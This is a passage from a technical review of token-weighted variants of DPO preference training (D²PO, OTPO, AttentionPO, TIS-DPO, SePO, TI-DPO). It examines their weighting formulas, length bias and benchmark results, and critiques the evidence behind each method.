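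In a human evaluation with Gemma2-9B, four people each compared 50 pairs of answers from AlpacaEval 2 and 50 from Arena-Hard, in random order. D²PO won 116 comparisons, tied 36 and lost 48 on AlpacaEval 2, and won 107, tied 62 and lost 31 on Arena-Hard. Counting ties as half a win, its win rates were 67% and 69%, which are too high to be due to chance. But D²PO made this model's answers longer than DPO did at β = 0.1, and the evaluators judged accuracy, relevance and completeness, so length may have helped.

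### Testing the decay itself

Shao and colleagues take the poor results at γ = 1.01 as evidence that early tokens are crucial, but a γ above 1 also increases the total weight of each response, and does so disproportionately for longer ones. At γ = 1.01, a 300-token response has a total weight of about 1,880 and a 100-token response about 170, a ratio of 11, compared with 3 in plain DPO. The total for the longer response is also about six times as large as in DPO, which has a similar effect to raising β. The models' scores ended up close to those from before training, as one would expect if a very large β had kept the models near the reference.

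They also compared four shapes of decay on Gemma2-9B with regenerated pairs. T is the length of the response.

| Shape | Token weight at position t | Length-controlled win rate | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (D²PO) | γ^t | 59.7 | 1,950 | 66.4 |
| Power law | 1 / t^γ | 57.7 | 2,011 | 71.2 |
| Head | 1 up to γT, then 0 | 54.7 | 1,762 | 57.4 |
| Linear | 1 − t / (γT) up to γT, then 0 | 54.5 | 1,713 | 59.4 |
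| None (DPO, β = 0.1) | 1 | 53.4 | 1,737 | 56.7 |

The paper's text describes head and linear decay as worse than plain DPO, though both score slightly higher here. Linear decay is the most informative case because, if γ is close to 1, it puts about three quarters of the weight on the first half of a response, but its total weight still grows in proportion to length. It gained only about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and less than three on Arena-Hard. The two shapes that did much better also limit the growth of the total weight and shrink the margin, so their advantage may have little to do with favoring early tokens.

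### Loss against the length gap

To examine length bias, Shao and colleagues plotted the loss of 1,000 random training pairs against their length gap, the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's, from −400 to 400 tokens. With DPO, the loss was large when the chosen response was longer and small when it was shorter. With D²PO, this difference was smaller. They interpret this to mean that DPO concentrates on the pairs with large losses, which trains the model to prefer long answers, and that D²PO corrects this imbalance.

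The first step of this argument is right, since pairs with larger losses do get stronger updates. The plot also counts against SamPO's explanation of length bias. If longer chosen responses had inflated margins, their losses would be small, but the plot shows the opposite. This is consistent with both responses losing probability during training.

The plot is weaker evidence that decay is the right remedy, because any method that shrinks the margins brings all losses closer to 0.693. For example, margins of −1.5 and 1.5 give losses of 1.70 and 0.20, and dividing β by ten changes these to 0.77 and 0.62. Shao and colleagues show no curve for DPO with a smaller β. They also don't say which model they used or how far training had gone, though it must have begun, since every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, DPO slightly shortened all three models' answers,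 so an imbalance in the loss need not make a model wordy.

### Answers whose value comes late

Decay is riskiest when the important text comes late. Suppose a rejected 500-token solution to a math problem goes wrong only in its last 20 tokens. Plain DPO gives those tokens 4% of the total weight. D²PO at γ = 0.98 gives them about 0.002%, so the loss penalizes the solution almost entirely for its correct steps.

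Shao and colleagues did test two of their models on mathematics, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems:

| Training | Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Llama3-8B, MATH | Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | Gemma2-9B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 7.9 | 87.4 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 7.8 | 88.5 | 19.4 |
| D²PO | 72.0 | 8.5 | 88.9 | 21.2 |

D²PO beat DPO in every comparison, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, although Llama3 still scored well below its starting score on GSM8K after D²PO training. These models were trained on general instructions, so the results show that decay does no extra harm to existing math skills, but not what happens when the training pairs are themselves long derivations.

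Evidence from reasoning tasks is mixed. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the first 40% of each response, accuracy on reasoning comparisons rose from 70% to 81% with one dataset and fell from 71% to 67% with UltraFeedback. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that swapping the first token of a solution can influence the length of the reasoning, which supports the view that openings matter. But the positions most sensitive to that swap also occurred later in the solution.

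Reinforcement learning on math problems has also succeeded with weights that favor late tokens. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) modifies GRPO, a method that samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces the better ones. In one variant, the token weights rise with position, from 1 toward 50 when the decay parameter is 0.98, which is nearly the reverse of D²PO's weighting. Another variant weights both ends of the solution more than the middle. All the variants beat uniform weights. Unlike in DPO, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that earlier tokens matter more.

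Openings can also be the least informative part of a response. *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking* (2025) estimated token importance from how much sampled answers differed at each position. It gave almost no weight to stock phrases such as "The video shows" and much more to the middle of the answer. *GAW-PO* (2026), which computes weights for preference pairs from gradients, tends to put the largest weights near the point where a rejected response first goes wrong. That point may come in the first sentence or the last, and weights based only on position can't adjust for the difference.

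## Weights from comparing the two responses: OTPO and AttentionPO

Two methods set token weights by comparing the content of the chosen and rejected responses. OTPO, which Li and colleagues introduced along with the general weighting formula in the first section, gives more weight to tokens that resemble tokens in the other response. AttentionPO, which Huang, Li and colleagues proposed in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, has the model judge which response is better and gives more weight to the tokens it attends to while judging. OTPO gives both responses the same total weight, whereas AttentionPO keeps each response's total the same as in plain DPO.

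### How OTPO turns similarity into weights

OTPO borrows its method from optimal transport, the problem of finding the most efficient way to move material, such as sand from heaps into holes. The best plan fills the holes with the smallest total distance traveled, summed over every unit of sand. In OTPO, the tokens in the chosen response are the heaps and those in the rejected response are the holes, each with a size of 1. The distance between two tokens is how differently the model represents them.

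In the standard problem, the sand must fill every hole exactly, which is impossible when the responses differ in length. OTPO therefore uses unbalanced optimal transport, which allows a plan to leave some sand behind or a hole partly empty in return for a penalty. A token with no close counterpart in the other response is expensive to move, so the plan moves less of it. The amount moved becomes the token's weight:

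1. Run both responses through the model and take the vector that its last layer produces at each token.
2. Compute the distance Mᵢⱼ between the vectors of chosen token i and rejected token j, for every pair of tokens.
3. Find the plan Γ, a table of amounts Γᵢⱼ, that minimizes

   Σ Γᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ + ε₁ Σ Γᵢⱼ log Γᵢⱼ + ε₂ [ KL(row sums, 1) + KL(column sums, 1) ]

4. Add up each row to get the weight of a chosen token, and each column to get the weight of a rejected one.
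5. Rescale the weights so that each response's total equals the shared length.

The first term is the transport cost. The second spreads the plan over many pairs of tokens, and the third penalizes any token whose row or column sum differs from 1, its weight in plain DPO. Li and colleagues set ε₂ to 0.2. They set ε₁ to 1 for UltraFeedback and to 0.1 for HelpSteer2, a smaller preference dataset. The row sums and column sums have the same total, so the two responses have equal total weight even before rescaling.

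The formula reveals what kind of similarity counts. Write u for the weights of chosen tokens before rescaling and v for those of rejected tokens. Setting the derivative to zero at ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0.2 shows that

uᵢ^1.2 is proportional to Σⱼ e^(−Mᵢⱼ) / vⱼ^0.2

A nearby rejected token adds much more to this sum than a distant one. A token's weight is roughly the number of close neighbors it has in the other response, so a common word with several close neighbors can get more weight than a rare word with only one.

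In the worked pair from the first section, suppose that the opening tokens have the closest matches. The six chosen tokens might get weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the four rejected ones 1.3, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8, so that each set totals 4. The weighted sums are 0.72 and 0.17, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.055, compared with SamPO's average of 0.04 for the same totals.

### The capital of France

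Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What is the capital of France?" The chosen response begins "The capital of France is Paris" and then mentions the city's art, culture and history. In one version of the example, the rejected response also gives the answer in a full sentence and then lists French writers. As intended, the tokens of the chosen response's direct answer get weights above 1.5, while optional details, such as "known for its art" and the list of writers, get weights below 0.7.

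In another version, the rejected response opens with "France's big city? That's Paris, I guess." The published paper prints a weight for every token, and these are some of the weights in the chosen response:

| Token | The | capital | of | France | is | Paris | first comma | art | history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.48 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

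"Paris" gets a high weight, but "The" and a comma get more, and "capital" gets slightly less than "history". This is what one would expect from counting neighbors, since the rejected response contains "The" and several commas but never "capital". The weights are also fairly even, with every token in the chosen response except the four heaviest between 0.84 and 1.07.

### Should agreement count for more?

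Li and colleagues reason that people can elaborate on an answer in many ways, so the parts that two responses share are more likely to address the question. They consider this especially plausible when the same model wrote both responses. They compare this premise to majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

A preference between two responses must come from something that differs between them, which is an objection to giving more weight to what they share. If both responses begin with the same words, those tokens have the same context, log-ratios and gradients. They cancel out of the margin if their weights are the same in both responses, however large those weights are. OTPO's total weight is fixed, so any extra weight on these tokens is taken from tokens the model could learn from. Two responses from one model may also share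 stock phrases or the same mistake.

Shared content is more useful when it appears in different contexts. Giving weight to "Paris" in both responses about France trains the model to prefer stating the answer confidently to guessing. Many differences between responses have nothing to do with quality, such as whether a response mentions museums or novelists. Down-weighting unmatched text reduces that noise, but it can also reduce the weight on a decisive error that appears in only one response.

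OTPO might still catch some errors of this kind. A last-layer vector mainly serves to predict the next token, so the vectors for "Lyon" and "Paris" could be close if similar text is likely to follow them. The wrong city would then keep much of its weight. Li and colleagues did not test OTPO on pairs with a known error.

As further support, Li and colleagues compared OTPO's weights with token importance in ArmoRM, the reward model that had ranked their training responses. They replaced one token at a time with padding and measured how much the score fell. These drops had a correlation of 0.76 with OTPO's weights, which they again illustrate with the France example. But a token can matter a great deal to the score of each response without explaining why one scored higher, as when both responses name Paris and removing it lowers both scores.

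Other methods start from the opposite premise and discount what the two responses have in common. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO, 2025) reduces the weight of shared content, because DPO would otherwise raise the probability of the same content in one response and lower it in the other. *GAW-PO* reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients align with those of chosen responses. In the GAW-PO paper's tests on 11 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, reasoning and coding, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, plain DPO 41.02 and AAO 40.52. The tests did not include OTPO, so they don't show which premise is better.

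### OTPO's results

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of prompts, about 60,000 from UltraFeedback and 9,000 from HelpSteer2. They regenerated the pairs with the model being trained and ranked the responses with ArmoRM. They tuned β for DPO and reused it for every other method except SimPO.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average answer lengths in brackets. The paper's text describes the lengths as tokens, but they are evidently characters, since the untrained 8B model averaged 421 tokens in the SamPO experiments.

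| Method | 8B, UltraFeedback | 8B, HelpSteer2 | 3B, UltraFeedback | 3B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.92 (1,899) | 22.92 (1,899) | 17.97 (2,041) | 17.97 (2,041) |
| DPO | 48.14 (2,168) | 27.91 (1,945) | 26.02 (2,094) | 19.99 (1,970) |
| SimPO | 47.56 (1,756) | 26.77 (1,984) | 22.58 (1,944) | 19.03 (1,996) |
| SamPO | 52.17 (1,806) | 26.95 (1,991) | 24.08 (2,084) | 18.58 (2,018) |
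| LD-DPO | 52.10 (2,036) | 28.55 (1,956) | 26.56 (1,909) | 20.29 (1,939) |
| OTPO | 53.37 (1,791) | 29.64 (1,991) | 26.97 (2,075) | 20.50 (2,000) |

OTPO came first in all four settings, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The paper marks all four results as significantly better than the others with 99% confidence but doesn't describe the test, and such confidence is hard to believe for a 0.2-point lead on 805 instructions. The abstract's figure of up to 10.9% improvement over DPO is relative and amounts to 5.2 points. OTPO also led on two further models trained on HelpSteer2, by 1.5 points on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and 2.1 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and this consistent ranking is better evidence for it than any single gap.

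OTPO's effect on length varied. On the 8B model with UltraFeedback, DPO lengthened answers by 14% and OTPO shortened them by 6%. With HelpSteer2, OTPO's answers were longer than DPO's on both models. Li and colleagues attribute length bias to the chosen response usually having the larger total weight, but in all four settings the chosen response in their training data was usually the shorter one. DPO still lengthened answers in three of the four, so neither a larger total weight on chosen responses nor a simple preference for length in the data explains the growth.

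OTPO did best on summarization, where Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare 256 summaries with those of the starting model. OTPO won 71.9% of the time, SamPO 63.3%, SimPO 55.5%, DPO 54.7% and LD-DPO 44.4%. But any summary longer than 48 words counted as a loss, so the win rates partly measure how often each model stayed within the limit. The paper doesn't report the lengths of these summaries.

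On the 8B model with UltraFeedback, OTPO lowered the GSM8K score from 75.6 to 70.5, while DPO lowered it only to 75.0. SamPO and LD-DPO lowered it by about as much as OTPO, so the transport plan is unlikely to be the cause. In the other three settings, OTPO's GSM8K score was slightly higher than the untrained model's.

Two human experts also compared answers from the trained 8B models with answers from the untrained one, on 50 questions per method. A tie counted as half a win.

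| Win rate against the untrained model (%) | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46 | 50 |
| SimPO | 56 | 54 |
| SamPO | 48 | 46 |
| LD-DPO | 56 | 48 |
| OTPO | 62 | 64 |

Both experts rated OTPO highest, but a win rate based on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven points. The experts judged the same questions, and their judgments had a correlation of only 0.37, so combining them adds less information than doubling the sample would. Conciseness was one of the criteria, which may have favored OTPO's shorter answers. The experts also saw no improvement from DPO, even though it had more than doubled the model's win rate under the AlpacaEval judge.

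*Compass-v3* (2025) describes a later use of OTPO in a language model that Shopee built for online shopping in Southeast Asia. Several of the method's authors worked at Shopee.

### What the transport plan adds

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler way to favor similar tokens. It compares each token's vector with the average vector of the other response and converts the similarities into shares of the same total weight that OTPO uses. On the 8B model with UltraFeedback, this variant reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.28%, against OTPO's 53.37%. Its raw win rate was 1.5 points lower than OTPO's, and its answers were 2% shorter. Matching individual tokens to each other made almost no difference, and even uniform weights with the same totals came within a point of OTPO.

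Removing the rescaling had a much larger effect, lowering the length-controlled win rate to 26.38%, only 3.5 points above the untrained model. Li and colleagues explain that the plan's total varies widely from pair to pair, which makes the updates too aggressive. They also show that the size of the gradient fluctuates sharply.

A large effective β may be part of the reason. Before rescaling, each token's weight grows with the number of its neighbors, so the total weight of a long response can far exceed its length. This would keep the model close to where it started, as seems to have happened when D²PO's weights rose with position. The size of the effect depends on the typical distances between token vectors, which the paper doesn't report.

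The other choices of scale follow the same pattern. Rescaling both totals to the average length of the two responses gave 52.79%, and rescaling them to the longer length gave 49.85%. Li and colleagues did not retune β for these variants, so the results don't show that the shared length is the best total.

### How AttentionPO computes its weights

AttentionPO asks the model itself what matters in a comparison. In each layer, a language model updates its representation of a token by taking a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The weights in this average are called attention, and AttentionPO reuses them as token weights:

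1. Show the reference model the prompt and both responses, and ask for a one-letter verdict, A or B, on which is better. The prompt doesn't reveal which response the dataset prefers.
2. Record how much attention the verdict token pays to each response token in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism.
3. Swap the order of the responses, repeat, and average the two results. This reduces any bias toward the response in a particular position.
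4. Scale the attention within each response so that it adds up to 1.
5. Correct the first token's share, then multiply every share by the response's length.

The correction deals with the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever they are. In Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, the first token of a response received 12.6% of the attention and the second 3.4%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the shares were 8.3% and 2.1%. In any response of at least five tokens, AttentionPO gives the first token an average share and distributes the rest among the other tokens in proportion to their original shares.

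The weights stay fixed during training, so the method needs only two extra passes through the model per pair. It uses these weights even when the verdict disagrees with the dataset's label.

The resulting weights are much more uneven than OTPO's. In the training data for the Instruct model, the heaviest token in a chosen response held 9% of the weight on average, and the average length was 357 tokens. In a response of that length, a token with 9% of the weight would count about 33 times as much as in plain DPO. Very short responses raise the average share, so the typical ratio is probably lower.

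### The length signal stays in place

AttentionPO multiplies each token's share by the length of the response, so each response's total weight equals its length, as in plain DPO. Huang and colleagues chose this scale to stay consistent with DPO's objective. AttentionPO therefore tests whether distributing weight better among a response's tokens improves a model, and it doesn't correct the difference in total weight between long and short responses.

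It could still affect length by changing how much the model learns about stopping. The judge prompt surrounds each response with other text, so the tokens at the response's edges can differ from those in training. Tokens without a match get a weight of 0. If the end token has no match, the chosen response no longer teaches the model where to stop. Huang and colleagues report that more than 95% of tokens usually have a match, but not whether the end token does.

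### AttentionPO's results

Huang and colleagues trained the base model on the original UltraFeedback pairs and the Instruct model on regenerated ones. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so the scores aren't comparable with those in other sections. They used DPO and SimPO models released by Meng and colleagues, and trained the OTPO models themselves with Li and colleagues' settings.

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
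|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-SFT, untrained | 9.20 | 4.63 | 9.92 | 5.47 |
| DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 38.54 | 6.54 |
| SimPO | 32.26 | 29.11 | 47.01 | 6.13 |
| OTPO | 24.24 | 14.43 | 46.31 | 6.22 |
| AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 49.72 | 6.52 |
| Instruct, untrained | 33.60 | 32.60 | 37.57 | 6.78 |
| DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 53.98 | 6.73 |
| SimPO | 56.79 | 47.73 | 54.94 | 6.51 |
| OTPO | 51.26 | 44.65 | 52.60 | 6.91 |
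| AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 52.06 | 7.19 |

On the Instruct model, AttentionPO's length-controlled win rate was almost 12 points higher than DPO's and 4 points higher than SimPO's. Averaged over three rounds of evaluation, its lead over SimPO was 3.2 points, which was larger than the variation between rounds. But it scored below DPO, SimPO and OTPO on Arena-Hard.

On the base model, the results were nearly the reverse. AttentionPO had the best Arena-Hard score, but its length-controlled win rate was 1.3 points below DPO's, 2.7 below OTPO's and 10.7 below SimPO's. Its raw win rate was 2.5 points above DPO's. Since it beat DPO only before the correction for length, its answers were probably longer.

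Huang and colleagues report answer lengths only for Arena-Hard, and those for the base model support this reading. AttentionPO's answers averaged 1,157 tokens, against 1,254 for the untrained model, 921 for DPO and 796 for SimPO. They were 26% longer than DPO's, although Huang and colleagues describe them as no longer than those of the untrained model or the other methods, and conclude that verbosity didn't produce the gains. Since Arena-Hard has no length correction, some of AttentionPO's 11-point lead over DPO may come from length. On the Instruct model, AttentionPO's answers averaged 553 tokens and DPO's 533, so length can explain much less there.

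### What the attention weights measure

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average share of a response's weight. For the base model, seven of the top ten in chosen responses are labels or judgments such as "True", "False", "Yes", "No", "Neutral" and "Positive". For the Instruct model, the list also includes "(Note" and pieces of negations such as "doesn't". It seems sensible for a judge to give these words more weight, because a wrong "Yes" can make the whole answer wrong.

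However, the list is partly an artifact of short responses. Shares add up to 1 within each response, so the average share is 0.25 in a four-token answer and 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. UltraFeedback includes classification questions whose whole answer may be "Neutral" or "True", and these tokens would rank high even if the judge spread its attention evenly. Responses of fewer than five tokens also keep the attention sink, which raises the share of a label that is the first token. In rejected responses, the fragment "Ye" has an average share of 0.82, which is hard to explain unless those answers contain little else.

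Attention is also a doubtful measure of importance. Huang and colleagues review earlier research that found one can sometimes change a model's attention without changing its output, and they say they do not assume attention is interpretable. A model about to give a one-word verdict may also attend to "Yes" and "True" because they look like verdicts.

AttentionPO's results across layers add to this doubt. Of the five layers tested in the Instruct model, the last gave the best results, and the first also did better than the middle ones. In the first layer, the verdict token's representation doesn't yet contain any information from the responses, so its attention can depend only on which tokens they contain and where those tokens are. Weights from that layer may still help, for example by favoring words that carry more content, but they can't reflect a judgment of quality. OTPO's weights correlated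 best with ArmoRM's attention in the middle layers, which worked worst for AttentionPO.

The best evidence that the weights contain useful information comes from swapping them between models. Training the base model with the Instruct model's attention raised its length-controlled win rate from 21.55% to 26.97% and its Arena-Hard score from 49.72% to 58.21%. The reverse swap lowered the Instruct model's length-controlled win rate from 60.77% to 48.54%, about the same as plain DPO's. The results therefore depend on which model supplies the attention, and uneven weights alone are not enough. Huang and colleagues didn't try shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response, which would show how much the results depend on which tokens get the most weight.

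Removing the sink correction made little difference. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, to 61.14%, and the other three scores fell slightly, although the paper says this variant did worse on every benchmark. Combining attention across all layers using attention rollout lowered the length-controlled win rate to 54.84%.

Huang and colleagues also had the Instruct model rate the importance of each part of a response in writing, from 1 (filler) to 5 (critical content). The model often failed to reproduce the response accurately while scoring it, so they kept only about 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs and trained for five epochs instead of one. The length-controlled win rate was 57.95%, nearly 3 points below that of the attention weights, but the Arena-Hard score was 61.41%, more than 9 points above. The cause of these differences is uncertain because the data and number of epochs also changed.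 Still, explicit scores are easier to check than attention because a person can see whether the model has marked the decisive step of a solution as filler.

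## Weights from estimated token rewards and gradients: TIS-DPO, SePO and TI-DPO

A method can estimate how much each token contributes to the quality of its own response, rather than compare two responses, and then train mainly on the tokens that contribute most. This makes sense if a few tokens account for most of the quality. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assign a reward to every token in a sample of responses. In chosen responses to general instructions, 35.6% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward.

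If padding earns little reward, such weights should also reduce its influence on training. This depends on whether the estimator recognizes padding and whether a response's total weight still grows with its length.

### TIS-DPO: correcting for unequal rewards

TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling DPO, 2024) defines ideal training data as data in which every token in a chosen response has the same expected reward, and every token in a rejected response has the same lower one. Plain DPO's equal token weights would suit such data. Real responses mix decisive tokens with filler, so TIS-DPO reweights the tokens to imitate the ideal data.

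Importance sampling is a way to estimate an average for one population from a sample of another. If 80% of the people in a survey are women but women make up half the population, each woman's answer gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each man's gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. TIS-DPO applies the same idea to tokens, with a weight that depends on the token's reward r:

w = k · exp( μ r )

Here k is a constant, and μ is positive for chosen responses and negative for rejected ones. High-reward tokens therefore get more weight in a chosen response, and low-reward tokens get more weight in a rejected one. Exponential weights are the standard way to shift an average while changing the distribution as little as possible.

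Nobody knows the true reward of a token, so TIS-DPO estimates it with two contrasting models, one inclined toward good responses (π⁺) and one toward bad ones (π⁻). Both read the same text up to the token, and the log of the ratio of their probabilities replaces r:

w = k · exp( μ · clip( log [ π⁺(token) / π⁻(token) ], L, U ) )

If the good model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the bad model gives it 0.3, then with k = 1 the token has a weight of 2 in a chosen response (μ = 1) and 0.5 in a rejected one (μ = −1).

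The way to build the pair with the least compute is to give one model two opposite prompts, for example one asking for harmless answers and one asking for harmful answers. Developers can also fine-tune one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The option that takes the most compute is to train one copy with ordinary DPO and another with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, which brings the total number of DPO runs to three.

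The clipping bounds L and U stop a few extreme ratios from dominating the sum. With bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, for example, the weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in chosen responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones.

These weights are better understood as a plausible heuristic, because importance sampling justifies them only loosely. Importance sampling corrects an average, but the DPO loss is a nonlinear function of a sum over tokens, so weighting the terms inside that sum is not the same as averaging the loss over ideal data.

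The formula doesn't make the total weights of the chosen and rejected responses equal, so a response's total still tends to grow with its length, as in plain DPO. Low weights on padding would narrow the gap, but clipping limits this effect. With a lower bound of −0.5, 200 tokens of padding in a chosen response still have a total weight of at least 121.

TIS-DPO's developers reported gains over DPO on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the rival method TI-DPO, also compared the two. Averaged over three models and six tests, TIS-DPO scored 61.1 and DPO 57.7. TIS-DPO led by 5.8 points on TruthfulQA and 4.0 on IFEval, but only 1.2 on GSM8K. The comparison includes no answer lengths, so it can't show whether TIS-DPO reduces wordiness.

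### SePO: training on selected tokens

SePO (selective preference optimization) replaces the pair of contrasting models with a small model trained by DPO, called the oracle, and the model from which that training started. It then drops most tokens entirely:

1. Fine-tune a small base model on ordinary conversations, then train it with DPO on preference pairs to get the oracle.
2. Score every token in the dataset by the log of its probability under the oracle divided by its probability under the base model.
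3. Keep the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one.
4. Train the main model on the kept tokens only.

With m⁺ and m⁻ for the numbers of tokens kept, the margin is

Δ = (β / m⁺) · Σ log π(kept chosen tokens) − (β / m⁻) · Σ log π(kept rejected tokens)

Each response's token weights add up to 1, whatever its length. A 300-token response keeps 90 tokens with a weight of 1/90 each, and a 100-token response keeps 30 with a weight of 1/30 each. The formula is close to SimPO's but has no target margin, and it needs no reference model during the main training.

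If the log-ratios in the worked pair were the oracle's scores and SePO kept half the tokens, it would keep the tokens scored 0.4 and 0.2 from the chosen response, along with one of the three scored 0.1. It would keep the tokens scored −0.1 and 0 from the rejected response.

Yang, Liu and colleagues justify the scores with the token-by-token derivation of DPO. But a single token's log-ratio also includes a change in expected future reward, so the score doesn't measure the token's reward alone. The score may still be useful for selecting tokens, since a token that leads to a good continuation is worth learning from.

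The SePO paper trained five models on UltraFeedback, using oracle models of about a billion parameters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-Chat-1.1B | 1.26 (1.43) | 1.95 (2.18) | 1.30 (3.70) | 3.55 (3.37) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.80 (4.12) | 5.72 (6.10) | 5.80 (6.00) | 7.10 (7.32) |
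| Pythia-6.9B | 5.00 (5.17) | 12.78 (13.27) | 11.80 (12.72) | 14.27 (13.60) |
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 5.40 (5.00) | 7.80 (6.71) | 13.58 (15.40) | 14.40 (14.91) |
| Llama2-Chat-13B | 8.40 (7.70) | 13.72 (13.37) | 16.40 (17.02) | 17.53 (18.41) |

SePO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and came first on Arena-Hard for every model. However, its lead over the next-best method on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and all these models are weak by current standards.

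Another experiment suggests that token selection contributed little to SePO's advantage over DPO. On Llama2-Chat-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.37% when SePO kept 10% of the tokens in both responses to 14.8% when it kept half, then stayed at about 14.7% as it kept more, up to nearly all of them. DPO scored 7.80%. Most of the improvement on this model therefore seems to come from averaging the log-probabilities and dropping the reference model, as SimPO also does. Selection did allow SePO to train on half the tokens without lowering the win rate.

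The effect of keeping more tokens also depended on which response they came from. For TinyLlama, keeping more tokens from the chosen responses generally helped, but raising the share of rejected-response tokens from 10% to 90% lowered the win rate at four of the five settings for chosen-response tokens.

SePO had the best MT-Bench score in 40% of the comparisons on math and coding, against 70% on writing, question answering and similar tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts the logic of a math or coding solution. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so this is weak evidence that SePO does worse on math and coding.

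### How good the oracle has to be

A small oracle can guide a much larger model, but not if the oracle is too small. With a 410-million-parameter oracle, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a length-controlled win rate of 13%, about the same as with DPO. With a 70-million-parameter oracle, it reached only about 5.7%, barely above its untrained score. The smaller oracles gave most tokens similar scores, which made it hard to separate important tokens from the rest.

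The amount of data mattered even more. When the oracle for TinyLlama-Chat trained on less than 40% of UltraFeedback, the main model ended up worse than before preference training. The threshold was 50% for Llama2-Chat-7B and 70% for Llama2-Chat-13B. This is surprising, because 40% of the dataset is about 24,000 pairs, and SamPO improved models by choosing tokens at random. The main experiments don't include a run with a random 30% of tokens. Such a run would show whether a poor oracle does worse than chance or SePO's loss is fragile for some other reason.

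SePO did perform better than other methods on low-quality data. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat-13B on HH-RLHF, an older dataset with weaker responses. DPO lowered the length-controlled win rate from 8.40% to 7.42%, while SePO raised it to 8.81%. SePO's gain is too small to mean much, but it was the only method that improved on the original model both on this measure and on Arena-Hard.

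### Selection without a separate model

Some methods select training tokens using the model being trained. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) scores each token by the difference between its log-probabilities under the current model and a reference model. If the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, every score is zero at the first step, and later scores only show where training has already changed the model. Using a different, stronger model as the reference avoids this, and the paper finds that stronger references give better scores, but developers then need access to such a model.

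*ConfPO* (2025) selects critical tokens by the model's own confidence, the probability it gives to each token. Training already computes these probabilities, so this takes much less compute than SePO's oracle or TIS-DPO's contrasting models. But confidence measures how predictable a token is, not whether it is good. A model may be unsure about "Paris" because the question is hard, or about "delightful" because many other adjectives would fit as well.

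Selecting the same fraction of tokens from every response leaves the ratio of the responses' total weights unchanged. For example, keeping 30% of the tokens in a 300-token response and a 100-token response leaves 90 and 30. The totals become equal only if the loss also divides by the number of tokens kept, as SePO's does.

### TI-DPO: gradients and a bell curve

TI-DPO (token-importance guided DPO) uses gradients to measure each token's importance. After the model processes a response, TI-DPO takes the score of the most likely next token and computes its gradient with respect to each earlier token's embedding, the vector that represents that token in the model's input. This gradient measures how sensitive the score is to the embedding, and the sum of its absolute values is the token's raw importance. TI-DPO then divides the raw importances by their total so that they add up to 1.

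These gradients can be noisy, so Yang, Lin and colleagues mix them with a bell curve centered on the middle of the response. For a response of T tokens with positions counted from t = 0,

P(t) = exp( −½ · [ ( t − (T − 1)/2 ) / (T/4) ]² )

weight = λ · importance + (1 − λ) · P(t), with λ = 0.7

TI-DPO also adds a triplet loss, which uses a response the model generates during training. The loss penalizes the model unless this response is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one, with distance measured by token log-ratios.

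The gradient measures how much a token influences the prediction of the most likely next token, which at the end of a finished response is often the one that ends the text. A token can strongly affect this prediction without being related to why a judge preferred the response. The formula doesn't compare the two responses or use their preference labels.

In the paper's example, a user with a headache asks what to do. The chosen response advises the user to seek medical attention promptly, and "promptly" has a weight of 1.00 while the next word, "and", has 0.03. These weights look sensible, but the full formula couldn't produce such a large difference between neighboring tokens when five other tokens weigh nearly as much as "promptly". The printed numbers may be the gradient scores alone, scaled so that the largest is 1.

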